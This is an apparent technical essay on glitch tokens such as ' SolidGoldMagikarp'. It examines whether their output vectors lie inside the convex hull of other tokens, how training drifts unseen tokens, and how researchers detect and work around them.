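In early 2023, some tokens that rarely occur in training text became famous because GPT models could not repeat them. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", said "distribute", and that it replaced " TheNitromeFan" with "182". Researchers now call such tokens glitch tokens. If their output vectors lay inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, no hidden state could make them the top prediction, and the theorem would explain part of this behaviour.

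### How the conjecture arose

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while clustering GPT's token vectors and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, and many were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 vectors.

They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary at temperature 0 and passed the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty", and the other 133 as "truly weird". Many of the truly weird tokens looked like fragments of online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary had been built partly from such text, but that the models' training text contained little of it.

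Interior tokens also tend to lie near the average of the output vectors. This led to the conjecture that the glitch tokens are interior.

### Three million random directions

One experimenter tested the conjecture on GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Standard convex hull software could not handle vectors that long, so the experimenter picked 3 million random directions and recorded which token scored highest in each.

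In GPT-J, 510 of the 50,257 tokens never came first. They included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" tokens, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control with 50,257 random vectors, every token came first at least 16 times.

A token wins about 60 times on average in this test, so chance can't explain the zeros. But a token with no wins may still be possible to produce, if it wins in very few directions. Zero wins in 3 million draws suggests only that the token wins in less than about one direction in a million, which is a twentieth of the average share.

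Being close to the average vector is weak evidence that a token can never come first. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average of GPT-J's vectors, while the mean distance is 1.003. In a random cloud of this size, the hull's core would reach to only about 3.5% of the typical distance, so a vector at 6.3% would be outside it and could come first, though by a rough calculation it would do so in fewer than one in 10^100 random draws. GPT-J's vectors aren't random, so this comparison can't settle whether " SolidGoldMagikarp" is interior.

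It is also unclear which matrix the experimenter used. The experimenter refers to "token embeddings" and assumes that the same matrix produces the output scores. This is true of GPT-2, but GPT-J has separate input and output matrices. The test also left out GPT-J's output biases, which Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp*. A high enough bias can let an interior token be the top prediction.

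The published distances suggest that the matrix was the input table. The 28 tokens nearest the average are between 0.0618 and 0.0643 from it. Land and Bartolo explain that in a model with separate input and output matrices, the input vector of a token that never occurs changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. Vectors that had shrunk to nearly zero would all be about the same distance from the average.

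If the experimenter did use the input table, the result isn't evidence about which tokens GPT-J can output. Even if the matrix was the output one, a score of zero is poor evidence that a model can't produce a token. The tokens that never won include 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are the letters, digits and punctuation marks of a US keyboard. Only 31 of those 93 are punctuation marks, so at least 41 letters or digits never won, yet language models routinely output single letters and digits, for example in code and formulas.

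The test refutes the strongest form of the conjecture, at least for the matrix used. Each of the other 48 "truly weird" tokens scored highest in some direction, so none of their vectors is in the interior of the convex hull.

### The dispute over GPT-2

A second blog post examined GPT-2. It first listed the tokens that don't score highest when the hidden state h equals the token's own output vector w_t, and called them "hard to speak". It then used a linear programme to search for any direction in which each of these tokens scores highest, and called a token "unspeakable" if the search found none.

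One example was " externalTo" in GPT-2 small. The solver found no direction in which this token's score exceeded every other token's by 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. It returned a direction for a margin of 1.00 × 10⁻⁷, but when the author recomputed the scores in that direction, " exting" scored slightly higher. The apparent success was a rounding error within the solver's tolerance.

The author later revised these results twice. In an edit to the post, the author reported that the code had left out a bias term, and that with it included, all the listed tokens in GPT-2 XL were unspeakable. In a separate comment, the author warned of an important bug that a reader had found. There were probably fewer truly unspeakable tokens than the post suggested, and more that were only hard to speak.

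The 2022 survey by Grivas and colleagues also contradicts the post. It found a winning hidden state for every token of GPT-2, apparently in the model's smallest version. A winning hidden state is stronger evidence than a solver's report that none exists, because the state is easy to check, while the report is only as reliable as the constraints in the code. However, the survey's evidence has a gap, because its search could count a tie as a win.

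The edit about the bias also conflicts with the geometry. A token that is the top prediction in some direction without biases can still be the top prediction with them if the hidden state vector is long enough. The post doesn't describe a limit on that length, so either the directions originally reported as winning or the new result must have been wrong.

The comment doesn't describe the bug. One possible cause is a default setting in SciPy's `linprog`, a common tool for linear programmes, that restricts variables to values of zero or more. With that setting, the solver would have missed every winning direction with a negative entry.

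GPT-2 has no output biases, so the forgotten bias probably came from its final LayerNorm. The author used TransformerLens, a library that merges LayerNorm's scales into the output vectors and turns its offset into a bias for each token. The survey, by contrast, allowed many hidden states that LayerNorm can't produce.

The survey therefore makes it unlikely that GPT-2 small has interior tokens, but it doesn't show that the final layers together can make each token the top prediction. For that, each token must meet the exact LayerNorm condition given earlier. Standard software could check this, because the left side of the condition is a convex function of the weights, but no one seems to have published results for GPT-2.

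GPT-2 XL is a further problem for the conjecture. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, its glitch tokens tend to be as far as possible from the average, not close to it. The token farthest from the average can't be interior. If a is the average and w_t is the farthest vector, then for every other token i,

(w_i − a)·(w_t − a) ≤ |w_i − a|·|w_t − a| ≤ |w_t − a|²

Both steps hold with equality only if w_i = w_t, so if no other token has the same vector, token t is the top prediction at h = w_t − a. This argument covers only the farthest token, but it shows that glitch tokens don't have to lie in the middle of the cloud.

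### Three reasons a token may never appear

If greedy decoding never produces a token, the output layer may be unable to rank it first for any hidden state, the hidden states that would rank it first may be too hard to reach with rounded numbers, or the network may never have learned to produce it.

| Why the token never comes first | Evidence for this | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted hidden state puts it first | Convex weights that reproduce its output vector, if there are no biases | Different output vectors or biases |
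| Its winning region is too small or awkwardly placed for rounded hidden states to hit | A largest ball smaller than the rounding error | Higher precision |
| Its region is large enough, but the network doesn't produce hidden states there | A sizeable region, but repeated failures to find an input that leads to it | More training examples |

Meyer and colleagues account for numerical precision in defining what a transformer can produce. They count a sequence as accessible only if the set of inputs that lead to it contains a ball of diameter ε, where ε is the smallest difference the model can distinguish. We can apply the same idea to a single token and the hidden states that make it the top prediction. The linear programme used by Grivas and colleagues already finds the largest ball of such states, so we can compare its size with the rounding error.

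Rare tokens are the most likely to fail such a test. Meyer and colleagues expected common tokens to have larger regions than rare ones. When they estimated the regions' actual sizes instead of assuming equal sizes, their upper limit on the length of accessible sequences became tighter in all seven models compared.

Meyer and colleagues' main result, that a model can't produce most long sequences, can't explain why a model fails to repeat a single token. But their experiments offer a way to test glitch tokens. They froze a model and adjusted between one and five input vectors to make greedy decoding reproduce a chosen text. This usually worked up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the critical length grew almost in proportion to the number of input vectors. A similar method could be used to search for input vectors that make a glitch token the top prediction.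 Finding them would prove that the whole network, not only its output layer, can produce the token. But these vectors need not correspond to any real text, and a failed search would not prove that the token is impossible to produce.

### Where training sends unseen tokens

Each training step changes the output vectors according to a simple rule. If token t is not the correct next token at a position with hidden state h, plain gradient descent changes its vector to

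w_t − η·p_t·h

Here η is the learning rate and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. If t is the correct next token, the vector becomes w_t + η·(1 − p_t)·h instead. If a token never occurs in the training text, every step therefore pushes its vector away from the current hidden state.

The parts of these pushes that vary between contexts largely cancel out. The rest moves the token's output vector away from the p_t-weighted average of the hidden states. All unseen tokens receive similar pushes, so their vectors tend to drift in the same direction and form a cluster. Gao and colleagues described this process in 2019 and called its result the representation degeneration problem. Land and Bartolo use the shared direction to find under-trained tokens.

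The push weakens as the token's probability falls. If h stays the same and the other logits hardly change, the token's logit falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training lowers it by only about 2.3. The optimiser Adam enlarges small gradients, which can prolong the drift. Weight decay pulls the token's vector back towards the origin.

Where a token's output vector ends up depends partly on the hidden states. If they all lie on one side of the origin, moving the vector towards the other side lowers the token's score in every context, so without weight decay it can keep drifting outwards. If the hidden states surround the origin, any move that lowers the score in some contexts raises it in others, so the position that best keeps the scores low is at a finite distance and may be near the middle. Together with differences in starting values and weight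 decay, this could explain why glitch tokens are near the average in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL, but no experiment has confirmed this.

A token that drifts outwards can easily be a corner of the hull. Suppose the toy vocabulary has an unseen token G at (−2, 0), to the left of the edge between B and C. At h = (−1, 0), G scores 2 and B and C score 1 each, so G is argmaxable. But if the network only produces hidden states with a positive first entry, A always scores higher than G. Training has then made G impossible to produce in practice, even though G is still a corner of the hull.

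A token can also be common in the input but never be the correct output. Land and Bartolo found an example in AI21's Jamba model. Its start-of-text marker had clearly occurred in training, but the highest probability the model gave it in their tests was about 10⁻⁸. The marker always comes first, so the model never had to predict it.

### When a solution exists but training misses it

Godey and Artzi tested whether training finds a solution that they knew existed. They invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated, so after the first symbol the model only has to copy. Their circle construction proves that two dimensions are enough for this with any number of symbols.

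They trained transformers with d = 576 on 41 million tokens of this language, with vocabularies ranging from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly. In sample outputs, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated the first symbol correctly, while the one with 131,072 mostly produced wrong symbols.

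Godey and Artzi blame the output layer. At each position, the training signal consists of V corrections, one per logit, but the layers below receive only d numbers computed from them. In five families of released models, the signal lost 95% to 99% of its magnitude at this step. A random list of V numbers would lose about as much, so the figure mostly reflects how much larger V is than d.

The experiment also changed how often each symbol appeared in training. Because the amount of training text was fixed, each symbol occurred about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times in the largest. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol. Still, the experiment shows that a token can have a usable winning region and be missing from the output even after hundreds of training examples, and a glitch token may have had no examples at all.

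Grivas and colleagues suggested a similar problem in 2022. They expected that a network would struggle to learn to reach regions that were hard to find with their reflection search, because training and the search both improve an answer step by step.

### How researchers find under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo first search the model's weights for under-trained tokens. If the input and output matrices are separate, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors, since weight decay shrinks the vectors of tokens that never occur in training. If the model uses one matrix for both, they measure how similar each output vector's direction is to those of known unused tokens. They then test the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat a normal token. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%.

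| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |

A major cause of glitch tokens seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary with different training data and has 200 confirmed glitch tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from its own training data and has only 10. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among the confirmed tokens in the two GPT-2 models tested.

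None of these counts shows how many tokens are interior. A token can stay below 1% in every test because of its geometry or because the model never learned to predict it. But if a token has a probability above 50% on even one of these prompts, it is argmaxable, because it is then the model's top prediction.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two later detection methods. GlitchHunter, from a study of seven models and 182,517 tokens, looks for dense clusters of similar token vectors. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

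Glitch tokens still occur in current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in ten open models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. In these tests, 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task, and 6.8% to 9.6% failed the repetition task.

These rates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests differ. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens in Tang and colleagues' test, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy of the string, which a model can fail to give even if the token's probability is well above 1%. They also included fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of suspects,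 but this explains little of the gap. In the open model OLMo, checking nearly the whole vocabulary raised the number of confirmed tokens only from 175 to 191.

### Is the problem in the input or the output?

A model can fail to repeat a token because it can't produce it or because it can't interpret it in the prompt. An exchange quoted in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* distinguishes these causes. When a user asked ChatGPT to repeat 'rawdownload' in quotation marks, it answered "LL", but it repeated the string correctly without the quotation marks. The tokeniser encoded the string as a single glitch token when it was in quotation marks and as two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", when it wasn't. ChatGPT could therefore write the string as long as the prompt didn't contain the glitch token.

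Tang and colleagues tested this idea on a much larger scale. Their method, GlitchPatch, replaces a glitch token in the prompt with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spell the same text. It chooses the replacement using prompts that aren't in the final test, and it doesn't change the model. On average across the ten models, it fixed 82.2% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

The output vectors stayed the same, so their position in the hull can't have stopped the model from repeating these strings. But the model may have written the strings with several smaller tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the glitch tokens themselves can be the top prediction. The remaining failures aren't necessarily interior tokens either. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, 5% of the glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in ordinary tokens, so GlitchPatch could not replace them.
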